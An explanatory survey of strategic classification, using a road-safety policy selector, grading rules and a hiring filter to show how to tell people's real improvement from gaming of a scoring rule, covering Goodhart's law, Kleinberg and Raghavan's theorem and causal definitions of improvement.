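# When people adapt to an AI's selection criteria: telling real improvement from gaming

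## What counts as improvement and what counts as gaming

Strategic adaptation means changing your behaviour, or what you submit, in response to the rule that will be used to judge it. Students study for a test, loan applicants open extra credit accounts to raise their credit scores, and firms write bids to suit a buyer's points table. Some of these changes make the student or the bid better, and others only raise the score. Computer scientists study this under the names strategic classification and incentive-aware machine learning. One branch of the research assumes that every adaptation is an attempt to fool the judge, and looks for rules that withstand it. Another allows that the applicant may really have improved. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, lists telling improvement from gaming among the key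 challenges.

### An AI that picks a road-safety policy

Suppose a government has money for one new road-safety policy a year. Ministries submit proposals and an AI model picks one. After a few rounds, the ministries have worked out that the model favors proposals that forecast many avoided deaths, cite evidence, and include a costed plan. Four of them change what they submit.

- The transport ministry drops a poster campaign and proposes crash barriers on the rural roads with the most head-on collisions. This is a better policy.
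- The health ministry keeps its plan for faster ambulances exactly as it was. It adds the studies on which its doctors had relied all along, and sets out the costs line by line.
- The interior ministry keeps its plan too, which is for more speed checks. Its analysts expect the checks to avoid 40 deaths a year. The proposal now says 120.
- The local government ministry had planned safer crossings near schools, which would prevent few deaths but many injuries, and would let more children walk. It moves the money to a junction where several drivers die each year. Its forecast is honest, and higher than before.

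The *selector* is whoever or whatever scores proposals and chooses among them. Here it is the AI model, but it can also be an agency or a formula. Each ministry is a *proposer*, a body that submits something and wants it chosen. The *criterion* is the rule the selector uses to turn what it can observe into a score. No selector can observe how many people a policy will save, so the criterion has to use *indicators* (called features in the technical papers), which are observable quantities that stand in for the quality the selector cannot observe. Here they are the forecast, the citations and the costing. *True quality* is how good the proposal is by the standard that the selection exists to serve.

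An *improvement* is a change made in response to the criterion that raises true quality, while *gaming* is a change made in response to it that raises the score without raising true quality. Two law professors, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), define gaming in nearly the same way in *The Algorithm Game*, and *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) puts the distinction in formal, causal terms. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of a health score based on food purchases and data from a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. Someone who takes up exercise and eats better raises both the score and their health, but someone who buys carrots without eating them and straps the Fitbit to the dog raises only the score. Bambauer and Zarsky attach no blame to the word. They also count it as gaming when a prospective home buyer starts using a credit card, and pays it off, only to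 build up a credit history, which few people would call cheating.

Whether a change counts as gaming also depends on how its real benefit compares with the gain in score. If the carrots and the dog slightly improved the person's health, the change would still be gaming, because the health benefit would be trivial compared with the gain in score. Many real changes are probably part improvement and part gaming. If the transport ministry forecasts that its barriers will prevent 90 deaths when they will prevent 60, its proposal contains both, and it is useful to ask how much of the higher score comes from each.

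Neither "improvement" nor "gaming" describes the health ministry's case well. Its score rose but its policy is no better, so under the definition it gamed the selector. Yet the model now has true information that it lacked before, and is more likely to choose well. It therefore helps to have a separate term, *presentation change*, for a change to a proposal's description that leaves its content the same. Such a change may inform the selector, as the health ministry's does, or mislead it. The interior ministry's figure of 120 is misleading, and is gaming in the ordinary sense.

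The same act can be either improvement or gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky discuss job applicants who stop posting certain photographs because employers look at them. This restraint gives an employer accurate information if it reflects the good judgement the employer is looking for, but it is gaming if it only hides antisocial behaviour. An outsider would see the same profile in both cases.

Checking the facts catches some gaming, but not all of it. Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish altered input, which is false reporting, from altered conduct, where the report is accurate but the conduct is for show. The interior ministry altered an input, and an auditor with access to its analysts' files could discover that. A ministry that commissioned ten hasty studies just to cite them would be altering its conduct, and every citation would be accurate. Bambauer and Zarsky admit that the distinction is blurry,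 since the Fitbit on the dog could count as either.

### The score, the target and the people on the roads

So far the only gap has been between the score and true quality, but three things can differ from one another: the score, what the selector is trying to measure (say, deaths avoided per dollar), and what is good for the people who use the roads. Their good includes their lives, but also their injuries, their time and whether their children can walk to school.

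The interior ministry made its score a less accurate measure of deaths avoided. The local government ministry's higher score is accurate, since its junction will save more lives than its crossings would have, but the switch made deaths avoided a worse measure of the wider good. Whether the switch counts as an improvement depends on what the government wanted the scheme to achieve. It does if the aim was to cut deaths, but if the aim was to make roads safer for everyone, the proposal may have become worse, and no audit of the forecast would reveal it.

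Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, cite Virginia Eubanks's example of a child welfare risk-assessment tool that took into account a family's history with public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that such a tool could lead families to avoid those services for fear of being labeled high-risk. These families would not be lying, but they could well be worse off.

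### Goodhart's law

People usually discuss the gap between a measure and its purpose as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who long advised the Bank of England. His own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), starts with monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate target that was easier to manage. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a measure of the money in an economy) that had moved most steadily with national income, and set a target for it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets.

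At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later wrote that he had intended this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation but no deeper analysis.

Goodhart's law applies even when the correlation is not a fluke. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later, and there is a good reason they do. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings.

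The Lucas critique in economics is a more rigorous relative of Goodhart's law. Robert Lucas argued that relationships observed under one policy cannot predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Steele points out that forecasters can get around this by building people's likely reactions into the analysis. Goodhart has since taken this approach himself. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study predictions from data that people can manipulate at a known cost, and work out how to adjust the prediction in advance to allow for the manipulation.

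The version most people quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern 1997), an anthropological paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is broader than Goodhart's statement, and blunter, since he described only a tendency. It is also easy to read too much into it, because something can lose its value as a measure when the thing it measures gets better everywhere. If every ministry learns to cost its plans properly, costing no longer helps the model tell good proposals from bad ones, but every plan now has proper costs and the government is better off.

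*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two degrees of failure. In the weak form of the law, optimizing the measure too hard is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If no ministry can exaggerate its forecast by more than a tenth, the highest forecast still probably belongs to a decent policy, but if one ministry can get away with claiming it will save a thousand lives, the model will pick the most exaggerated claim.

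Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which the link between a measure and a goal can break:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also means choosing its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents, has the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: at extreme values the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
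- Causal: the person using the measure intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link. Someone who builds many windmills where a model promised strong wind may slow the wind.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India, perhaps only a story, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Gaming belongs under the adversarial heading. The regressional kind happens even when every proposer is honest and nobody has adapted to the selection criteria. If the average policy would prevent 100 deaths, and the forecast errors and the policies' true effects follow bell curves of equal width, then the best estimate for a policy forecast to prevent 200 deaths is 150, because a forecast that high is probably part merit and part luck. The winning policy will usually fall short of its forecast, so a critic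 who takes the shortfall as proof of cheating will often be wrong. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest kind to deal with, because a selector can correct the forecasts itself if it has an estimate of how noisy they are.

The causal kind matters especially for written proposals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score the answers of other AI models, describes a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A selector that favours length will then get longer answers that are no better. Citations in the road-safety example could easily work the same way, because careful ministries cite more studies but adding citations does not make a ministry more careful.

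### Seven ways to prepare for a test

All four of those variants are failures, so they don't help in recognising success. Education researchers have had to deal with both success and failure, because a school that raises its test scores may or may not have taught its pupils more.

Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine that wants to hire interns with strong vocabularies. It can't test every word an applicant knows, so it tests 40, which works reasonably well if the words are chosen carefully. Now suppose someone teaches every applicant those 40 words just before the test. The applicants really do know the words, but their scores no longer show how strong the rest of their vocabulary is, which was the point of the test. The coaching causes this problem although the words were well chosen. Koretz calls it score inflation: a rise in scores without a matching rise in the wider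 skill.

He sorts test preparation into seven kinds. The last column gives a rough equivalent for the ministries.

| Kind | What teachers do | Koretz's judgement | A ministry's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working more effectively | Find better curricula or methods | Real gains | Replacing posters with crash barriers |
| Teaching more | Spend more time teaching | Real gains, up to a point | Putting barriers on more roads |
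| Working harder | Demand more work in school | Real gains, unless carried to excess | Spending longer on the design |
| Reallocation | Shift time and homework towards what the test covers | Depends on what gets less | Moving money from school crossings to a deadly junction |
| Alignment | Match lessons to the official standards behind the test | Reallocation by another name | Rebuilding the plan around an official list of aims |
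| Coaching | Teach small details of the test, such as its format | Usually wasteful or inflating, occasionally useful | Learning which layout the model reads best |
| Cheating | Break the rules | Always bad | Writing 120 for 40 |

The cases in between are harder to classify. Reallocation can be what a designer hoped for. If a test shows that pupils are weak at basic algebra, their teachers should spend more time on it. Scores become inflated when the topics that lose out also matter, but even then the pupils have learned what the test covered. Coaching can inflate scores even on the material tested. Pupils who learn to answer multiple-choice questions by striking out the wrong options will look better at equations than they are. But a few minutes spent showing young children how to fill in a machine-read answer sheet can make their scores more accurate, for much the same reason that the health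 ministry's rewrite was harmless.

People disagree most about alignment. Many think it protects against inflated scores, since the official standards describe what pupils ought to learn anyway. Koretz rejects this, because a test based on standards still samples only part of them. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, review what they call the alignment debate and note that fitting lessons to tests could help or harm the quality of teaching. The essay *Teaching to the test* argues that teachers cannot teach the exact contents of a secure test because they do not know them, and that talk of teaching to the test has diverted attention from plain cheating by educators. The point about secure tests is a fair reply to the case of the 40 words, but it is weaker against reallocation, because a teacher can reallocate with only a general idea of what the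 test tends to cover.

Koretz tells improvement from gaming by checking whether the gains also appear on other tests of the same subject and in life outside school. For the ministries, that would mean looking at what happened on the roads after the policy began, including injuries as well as deaths. This method is good but slow, and it works only for the policy the government adopted.

### A criterion that nobody can influence

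To prevent gaming, a designer might use indicators that proposers cannot change. Bambauer and Zarsky list this among the standard countermoves, alongside secrecy, which has drawbacks of its own. Their examples of facts that people find hard to change include education, employment and zip code. In the road-safety scheme, the model could score each ministry by the length of road in its care. The interior ministry would then gain nothing by writing 120, but the transport ministry would also gain nothing from its barriers and could go back to posters. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the general point that when behaviour cannot affect a rule's result, the rule removes the risk of gaming but also the chance to encourage the behaviour that the evaluator values.

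A selector that ignores everything applicants can change loses more information when it judges proposals than when it judges people. A lender can still learn something from a loan applicant's past, which is hard to change quickly, but a proposal's author chose everything in it, so the selector would have nothing left to judge.

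## A teacher's grading rule: when a scoring rule can reward real effort

A selector that has to use indicators people can change may still be able to steer what they do, and Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when. Their main example is a teacher who wants a class to study but sees only each student's test score and homework score. Studying raises both. Cheating on the test raises only the test score, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework score. The teacher announces how the two scores will make up the final grade, and the students decide how to spend their time.

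### The model

Each student has a fixed amount of effort, say ten hours, and can split it among studying, cheating and copying in any proportion. Each action adds to one or more indicators (here the two scores) at its own rate per hour. An indicator may have diminishing returns, so the tenth hour adds less than the first. The teacher can't see how students spend their hours, so the criterion can depend only on the scores.

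Kleinberg and Raghavan consider only monotone rules. Under a monotone rule, a higher score never lowers the grade, and from any starting point there is at least one score that would raise the grade if it increased. The simplest monotone rules are linear rules, which multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

The student wants only the highest grade. A proposer's *best response* to a rule is the change with the greatest net gain, weighing the higher score against the resources the change uses. Here the resource is time, since an hour spent cheating can't be spent studying. The model includes no punishment, so a risk of getting caught could enter it only as a lower return on cheating.

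### Two scores that are both easy to fake

Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. Studying is the slower way to raise either score, so everyone would cheat if the teacher graded only the test and copy if only the homework counted.

If each score counts for half the grade, an hour of studying adds half of 2 plus half of 2, or 2 points. An hour of cheating adds half of 3, or 1.5 points, and so does an hour of copying. The student therefore gets the highest grade by studying for all ten hours, even though studying is the slower way to raise either score alone.

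The weights don't have to be equal. If the test counts for a share *w* of the grade and homework for the rest, an hour of studying is still worth 2 points. An hour of cheating is worth 3*w*, which is at most 2 when *w* is at most two thirds. An hour of copying is worth 3(1 − *w*), which is at most 2 when *w* is at least one third. So for any test weight from one third to two thirds, studying earns at least as many points as cheating or copying. It ties with copying at one third and with cheating at two thirds.

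Studying is the student's best choice because it raises both scores, while each shortcut raises only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a similar example about restaurants. A restaurant can pay people to write good reviews or to check in at its address, but better food raises both its ratings and its visitor numbers. A review site that ranks restaurants on a balance of the two gives them more reason to cook well.

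If studying raises scores too little, no choice of weights will make students study. Suppose the course gets harder, and an hour of studying now adds only 1 point to each score. Studying is then worth 1 point an hour whatever the weights. Cheating and copying are worth 3*w* and 3(1 − *w*), which add up to 3, so at least one of them is always worth 1.5 or more.

A cleverer formula, such as a bonus for doing well on both scores, would not help. Three hours of studying add 3 points to each score, but so do one hour of cheating and one hour of copying. A student who cheats and copies instead of studying gets the same two scores and saves an hour. When studying added 2 points an hour to each score, this swap was a bad one because matching three hours of studying took four hours, two of cheating and two of copying.

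### The substitution test

The general condition asks whether a student can replace the action the teacher wants with something cheaper. Write *a*(*k*, *i*) for the amount that one unit of effort on action *k* adds to indicator *i*, before any diminishing returns. To test a desired action *j*, look for amounts of effort *y*(1), *y*(2) and so on, one for each action and none negative, that

- make the total effort *y*(1) + *y*(2) + … as small as possible, while
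- for every indicator *i*, the sum *a*(1, *i*)*y*(1) + *a*(2, *i*)*y*(2) + … is at least *a*(*j*, *i*).

This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Its answer, which Kleinberg and Raghavan write as κ, is the least effort that does as much for every indicator as one unit of the desired action. It can't be more than 1, because one unit of the desired action is always enough. In the easier course κ is 1. In the harder course it is two thirds, since 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying together do as much for every indicator as an hour of studying.

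If κ is below 1, no monotone rule can get anyone to put effort into the desired action. A student whose plan includes studying can replace each hour of it with the bundle that takes less effort. Every indicator stays at least as high, so under a monotone rule the grade doesn't fall. There is also always at least one indicator that would raise the grade if it went up, and the student can spend the leftover effort on that indicator. The new plan earns a higher grade, so a plan that includes studying is never the best response.

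The converse, that suitable weights exist if κ is exactly 1, is harder to prove. To find the weights, the proof assigns a value to each point on each indicator, which determines the value of an hour of each action. It chooses the point values that make an hour of studying as valuable as possible, with no action worth more than 1 an hour. Linear programming duality, a standard theorem, guarantees that the maximum value of an hour of studying equals κ. In the easier course, valuing every point at one quarter makes an hour of studying worth 1 and an hour of cheating worth three quarters. In the harder course, the best values are one third each, which make an hour of cheating worth 1 and an hour of studying only two thirds.

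Together, the two halves give Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem, that if any monotone rule can make a given division of effort a best response, some linear rule can too. So if a teacher finds that no weights work, no other monotone rule will either, and the teacher has to change what the scores respond to. In the harder course, making only the test more secure would be enough. If invigilators cut the return on cheating from 3 points an hour to 1, any test weight of two thirds or more makes studying a best response, even though copying homework is just as easy as before.

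The student's budget and diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether suitable weights exist. Suppose that after ten hours of studying, extra effort of any kind raises the homework score half as fast as at the start, while the test score still rises at its full rate. The homework score then needs more weight to matter as much. To work, the test weight must now be between one fifth and one half, rather than between one third and two thirds.

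Spreading the weight over several indicators works in the classroom example, but it can also reward gaming, as a second example with numbers from one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's proofs shows. An hour of writing practice adds 3 points to a student's essay mark, an hour in the laboratory adds 3 points to the science mark, and an hour spent briefing a ghostwriter adds 2 points to both. With equal weights, an hour with the ghostwriter adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of honest practice adds only 1.5. If more than two thirds of the grade rests on the essay, students practise writing, and if more than two thirds rests on science, they go to the laboratory. No weights will get them to do both, because an hour split evenly between the two kinds of practice adds 1.5 points to each mark, and the ghostwriter achieves the same in only 45 minutes. Whether spreading the weight helps depends on whether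 the real work or the shortcut raises several indicators at once. When there are many possible actions, it is also hard to work out which good ones a single rule can reward together. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that finding the largest such set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### The economists' version

Economists had studied a closely related problem for years. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides attention among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy signals of what the employee did, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus based on each signal. The paper's leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and give up on curiosity, creative thinking,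 and spoken and written expression.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when a good, objective measure of one task exists and employees respond strongly to bonuses. The harder it is to measure the other tasks competing for a person's attention, the weaker the case for rewarding the easily measured one. They suggest this is why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Their other remedy is to divide the jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and someone else does the rest.

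The two papers address different halves of the problem, with different remedies. Kleinberg and Raghavan's students raise their measured performance in undesirable ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers neglect whatever isn't measured, as the local government ministry did when it gave up the school crossings. Weakening the incentive helps only if people do some good work without it. Halving both weights in the classroom would change nothing, because the students care only about the grade and will spend all ten hours on it anyway. Dividing up the job would carry over more easily to road safety, where the government could hold one competition for policies that prevent deaths and another for policies that help children walk to school.

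### What the teacher has to know

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into indicators, which requires causal knowledge. A mistake can do a lot of harm, because with constant returns the whole class switches at once. Suppose an answer key starts circulating and raises the return on cheating from 3 points an hour to 4.5. Test weights between one third and four ninths would still make everyone study. But a teacher who hasn't heard about the key and keeps equal weights now gives 2.25 points for an hour of cheating and 2 for an hour of studying, so the whole class goes from only studying to only cheating.

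The students have to know both the rule and the rates, and they have to find the best plan without error. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the first requirement. It gives conditions under which people still put their effort where the selector wants it, even when they don't know the rule, don't know how their actions affect the indicators, or both.

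The assumption that everyone is alike matters more. Suppose one student has an older sister's homework, so an hour of copying adds 6 points to the homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 2.5 to the test score. For the student's neighbour, cheating adds 6 and copying adds 2.5. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score for both students. The first student will study only if the test counts for between two thirds and four fifths of the grade, and the neighbour only if it counts for between one fifth and one third. No single weighting will get both of them to study.

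Setting the grade to the lower of the two scores, which is a nonlinear rule, does work here. An hour of studying then raises the grade by 2 points. Without studying, either student would need 68 minutes to gain as much, with 48 spent on the weaker trick and 20 on the stronger one, so both study. This is an instance of a more general finding by Alon and colleagues. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) summarises the finding that once people differ in what their effort achieves, nonlinear rules can succeed where every linear rule fails. The theorem that a linear rule is enough holds for one student, or for a class of identical ones.

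### Pass marks

Many selectors only accept or reject, without giving a grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules work best for such yes-or-no decisions. A pass mark isn't monotone in their sense, because a student well above it gains nothing from another point.

With a pass mark, a student's temptation to cheat depends on how far below the mark they are. Suppose a pass is worth 100 units of effort to every student. Cheating takes 20 units and adds between 0 and 40 points, with every amount equally likely. Studying takes more effort and adds between 20 and 40 points, again with every amount equally likely. The table shows what students do at three different levels of effort for studying.

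| Cost of studying | Students who cheat | Students who study | Students who do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Less than 4 points short | 4 to 34 points short | More than 34 points short |
| 50 | Less than 12 points short, or 28 to 32 points short | 12 to 28 points short | More than 32 points short |
| 80 | Up to 32 points short | None | More than 32 points short |

The students just below the mark cheat in every row. Cheating gives someone 2 points short the small lift they need 95 times out of 100, so they have little reason to put more effort into a more dependable method. Someone 15 points short would fail more than a third of the time by cheating, so they study if the effort required is reasonable. At the middle level of effort, a second group of students, far below the mark, also cheats, because neither method gives them much chance of passing and cheating takes less effort. The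 people who game a pass mark are therefore often nearly good enough to pass, and not necessarily the weakest applicants.

A selector who expects this can raise the pass mark. Suppose a student needs 60 points' worth of knowledge to be competent, and studying takes 30 units of effort. With the pass mark at 60, a student at 57 cheats. If the school raises it to 66, the same student is 9 points short and studies instead. But a student at 63, who was already competent and used to pass without studying or cheating, is now 3 points short and cheats. The school makes fewer mistakes, but it leads a competent student to cheat.

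Ahmadi and colleagues find the same trade-off in a version of the problem where each applicant can change only by a limited amount. If the indicator that raises the score with the least effort reflects real improvement, the selector can use the true standard as its pass mark. If people can fake that indicator, the selector can raise the mark by exactly the most that anyone could gain by faking. It then accepts everyone who was qualified at the start and nobody else, but it gives up the chance to help anyone improve.

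Their other model has no single scale. A school has a list of possible graduation requirements, and a student can graduate by meeting any one of them. Each student picks the cheapest requirement on the list, and may meet it honestly or by faking. The school wants as many qualified graduates as possible and no unqualified ones, and can find the best list as follows:

1. Start with every requirement on the list.
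2. Look for a student who would fake the requirement that is cheapest for them, and cross that requirement off.
3. Repeat until no such student is left.

Suppose a student can graduate by portfolio, project or exam. They would buy the portfolio from someone else, or fake the project if there were no portfolio. If the school removes the portfolio and then the project, the student has to take the exam and learn the material. This procedure never removes a requirement that the school could have kept without someone faking it. If a student fakes a requirement because it is the easiest on a long list, it is also the easiest for that student on any shorter list that includes it, so they would still fake it.

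This simplicity depends on allowing no unqualified graduates. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best list becomes NP-hard if the school will accept a few unqualified graduates in return for more qualified ones. A school that doesn't know its students in advance can try out a list, see which requirement each student meets and whether they turn out to be qualified, and adjust. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), which restates the model, gives bounds on how many people a selector must observe before its list is likely to be close to the best one.

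### Selection in several rounds

When there is one score, one round, and two equally reliable ways to raise the score, people choose the one that takes less effort. If gaming takes less effort than improving, no pass mark will make them improve. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that repeated rounds can change this, because people carry part of a real skill into the next round, but not a faked score.

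Suppose a person keeps 80% of any new skill until the next round, and values effort saved in that round at 80% of effort saved today. Improving now saves later effort worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the effort put in, so the net effort is only 36%. In general, if a unit of improvement takes effort *c*, a share γ of the improvement lasts, and the person values next-round savings at a share β of today's, the net effort is (1 − βγ)*c*. Huang and colleagues prove that if this exceeds the effort of gaming, nobody will ever improve, however the selector sets its pass marks.

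If it is lower, a ladder of levels can help, with a higher reward and a higher pass mark at each level. Huang and colleagues add a "leg-up" effect, where a higher level brings better teaching or other resources that build skill on their own. They prove that a suitable ladder can take people to any level by honest effort alone, as long as promotion is rewarding enough and gaming isn't too easy. The levels must be spaced properly, because if they are too close together, people fake their way up and rely on the leg-up to build their skill.

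Simulations that started from the distribution of real American credit scores followed this pattern. When each point took 0.8 units of effort to gain by improvement and 0.4 by gaming, the simulated borrower improved honestly all the way up. When improvement took 1.5 units and gaming was unchanged, the long-run effort per point of improvement was 0.54, and the borrower stopped at the fifth of eight levels, where skill could be maintained without any effort to improve.

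The ladder can fail if its designer is too optimistic. When the designer in the simulation overestimated by 10% how much skill people retain, everyone ended up gaming, and the ladder lost 82% of its value. When the designer underestimated by 30% how much effort improvement takes, 99% of people gamed. Errors of the same size in the other direction did almost no harm. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume that people forget quickly and that improvement takes a lot of effort.

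*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), by the same three researchers, studies people who look only one round ahead. Small steps between levels again favour honesty. With small steps, a person who never games does better in the long run than one who never improves, unless gaming is far easier than improving or the reward for each level is very large. In simulations, the selector made more mistakes when people gamed most of the time but improved now and then than when they only gamed, because the occasional improvement got them to more levels at which they could cheat.

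### Prices and places

Making a metric harder to game can reduce gaming or increase it, depending on how the score is used. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) show that a partial fix can increase gaming when scores set prices, such as wages or loan terms, but that making the metric harder to game always reduces gaming when scores only rank people for a fixed number of places.

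A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a student's grade equals ability plus *k* times polish, where polish is anything that impresses examiners without making the student more able. Ability and polish are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Employers know this and pay graduates according to the ability their grades predict. The more the grade reflects polish, the less weight employers give it. The table shows how much a student gains from one more unit of polish.

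| Effect of polish on the grade (*k*) | Weight employers give the grade | Extra pay from one unit of polish | Rise in the ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

When *k* is 3, the grade mostly reflects polish, so employers give it little weight and the reward for polish is small. If the examiners lower *k* to 1, polish affects the grade less, but employers give the grade much more weight, and the reward for polish rises by two thirds. The reward falls only if they clean the grade further. Gans and Kominers find that partial cleaning backfires exactly when most of the variation in the metric comes from its gameable part, which here means when *k* is above 1.

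Now suppose a university gives its places to the students with the highest grades. The same number of students will get in however much anyone trusts the grades, so only the effect of one more unit of polish on a student's grade, relative to the spread of everyone's grades, matters. That effect falls steadily as *k* falls.

### Choosing one proposal from several

The road-safety scheme funds only the top-ranked policy each year, so Gans and Kominers' finding about ranks is the closest fit. If the government makes forecasts harder to exaggerate, the ministries should exaggerate less. That would no longer be assured if the AI model's score also decided how much money the winner received, because the score would then set a price as well as a rank.

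The classroom model fits the ministries fairly well, even though each one either wins or gets nothing. A ministry that can't see its rivals' scores wants the highest score it can get, because any extra point might put it ahead. It faces the same choice as a student working for a grade, and the government can apply the substitution test by asking whether there is an easier way to raise the forecast, evidence and costing scores together than designing a better policy. But the transport ministry may have good engineers while the interior ministry is skilled at producing optimistic forecasts, so the same weights may lead one to improve its policy and the other to exaggerate. The model also leaves out luck. When only the top score wins, a ministry that expects to come second has a reason to gamble on a bold claim.

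If ministries learn about the other bids, the best rival's score becomes a pass mark. The ministry just behind the leader then has the most to gain from exaggerating a little, and one far behind may not bother to compete.

Ahmadi and colleagues' lists suit loans and diplomas, which can go to everyone who qualifies, but are poorly suited to a contest with one winner. The work on several rounds applies in part, because the contest is held every year and a ministry that hires good analysts this year will still have most of them the next. But the contest has no levels to move up through, and a minister who expects to leave office before the next round has little reason to consider the savings.

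## A hiring filter that counts open-source work: improvement as a causal question

To use the substitution test, the teacher must already know which activities make students better. Employers often don't know this about the people they hire. Suppose a software company filters job applicants with a model that counts, among other things, their contributions to open-source projects (programs anyone may read and help write). Applicants find out and contribute more. Does this make them better engineers?

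Miller, Milli and Hardt use this example in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Working on open-source projects may teach people to program, in which case the new contributions make applicants more skilled. Or skilled programmers may be more likely to contribute, in which case the new contributions only raise applicants' scores.

The company's past data may fit both explanations equally well. Suppose contributions and skill follow bell curves, and engineers with one more unit of contributions are, on average, one unit more skilled. That pattern could arise because contributing builds skill, with some luck added, or because skill leads people to contribute more. If each applicant now adds one unit of contributions, their skill rises by one unit under the first explanation and doesn't change under the second.

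### Interventions and counterfactuals

An *intervention* sets one quantity, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets everything that depends on it adjust. Looking up engineers who have 50 contributions is observation, while getting an engineer to make 50 contributions is an intervention. An indicator is a *causal indicator* if intervening on it also changes true quality.

A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different. Suppose an engineer's skill is the sum of practice and talent, and someone with 3 units of practice has a skill of 5. Her talent must be 2, so with 4 units of practice her skill would have been 6. The average skill of people who have 4 units of practice could be quite different, because their average talent may not be 2. Applicants decide how to adapt based on where they start, so a selector needs to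 know what would happen to those particular applicants.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule induces as average true quality after people adapt to the rule, minus average true quality before. In symbols,

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people adapt to *f*] − E[*Y*],

where *f* is the rule, *Y* is true quality and E means the average. If the result is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. This treats the rule like a drug in a medical trial and asks what exposure to it does to people.

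The figure is an average, so it can be positive even when most people get worse. If one applicant gains 10 points of skill and four others lose 2 each, the average rises by 0.4 and the rule counts as encouraging improvement. Miller and colleagues also define improvement separately for people with given characteristics, which would reveal some of these losses. Oddly, a rule that nobody responds to has an improvement of zero, so it counts as gaming.

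### Scoring the wrong thing can still work

A rule that relies on a non-causal indicator doesn't always encourage gaming, and Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. In the hiring case, suppose that each unit of practice adds one unit of skill, and that skill leads people to contribute. The company scores only contributions. Contributions don't affect skill, so an applicant who only adds contributions is gaming the filter.

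But applicants can also change how much they practise. If an applicant changes practice by *p* and contributions by *c*, the cost is

½(*C*₁₁*p*² + 2*C*₁₂*pc* + *C*₂₂*c*²).

*C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ set the cost of changing each one alone, and *C*₁₂ describes how they interact. If *C*₁₂ is negative, increasing both together costs less than increasing each separately, perhaps because people who practise on real projects end up with code they can contribute. If it is positive, increasing both together costs more, perhaps because both take up the same free time.

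Take *C*₁₁ = 1.25, *C*₂₂ = 1 and *C*₁₂ = −0.5. The applicant wants to maximise *c* minus the cost. At the best choice, a little more practice or a few more contributions would bring no further net gain, which gives two equations:

- 1.25*p* − 0.5*c* = 0
- −0.5*p* + *c* = 1

The solution is *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 1.25, so the score rises by 1.25 and skill rises by 0.5. The company gives no credit for practice, but the applicant practises because it makes contributing easier. This plan costs 0.625 and leaves a net gain of 0.625. Without extra practice, the best plan is to add 1 unit of contributions, which costs 0.5 and leaves a net gain of 0.5.

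The table shows what happens when only the interaction changes.

| Interaction (*C*₁₂) | Change in practice | Change in score | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.5 |

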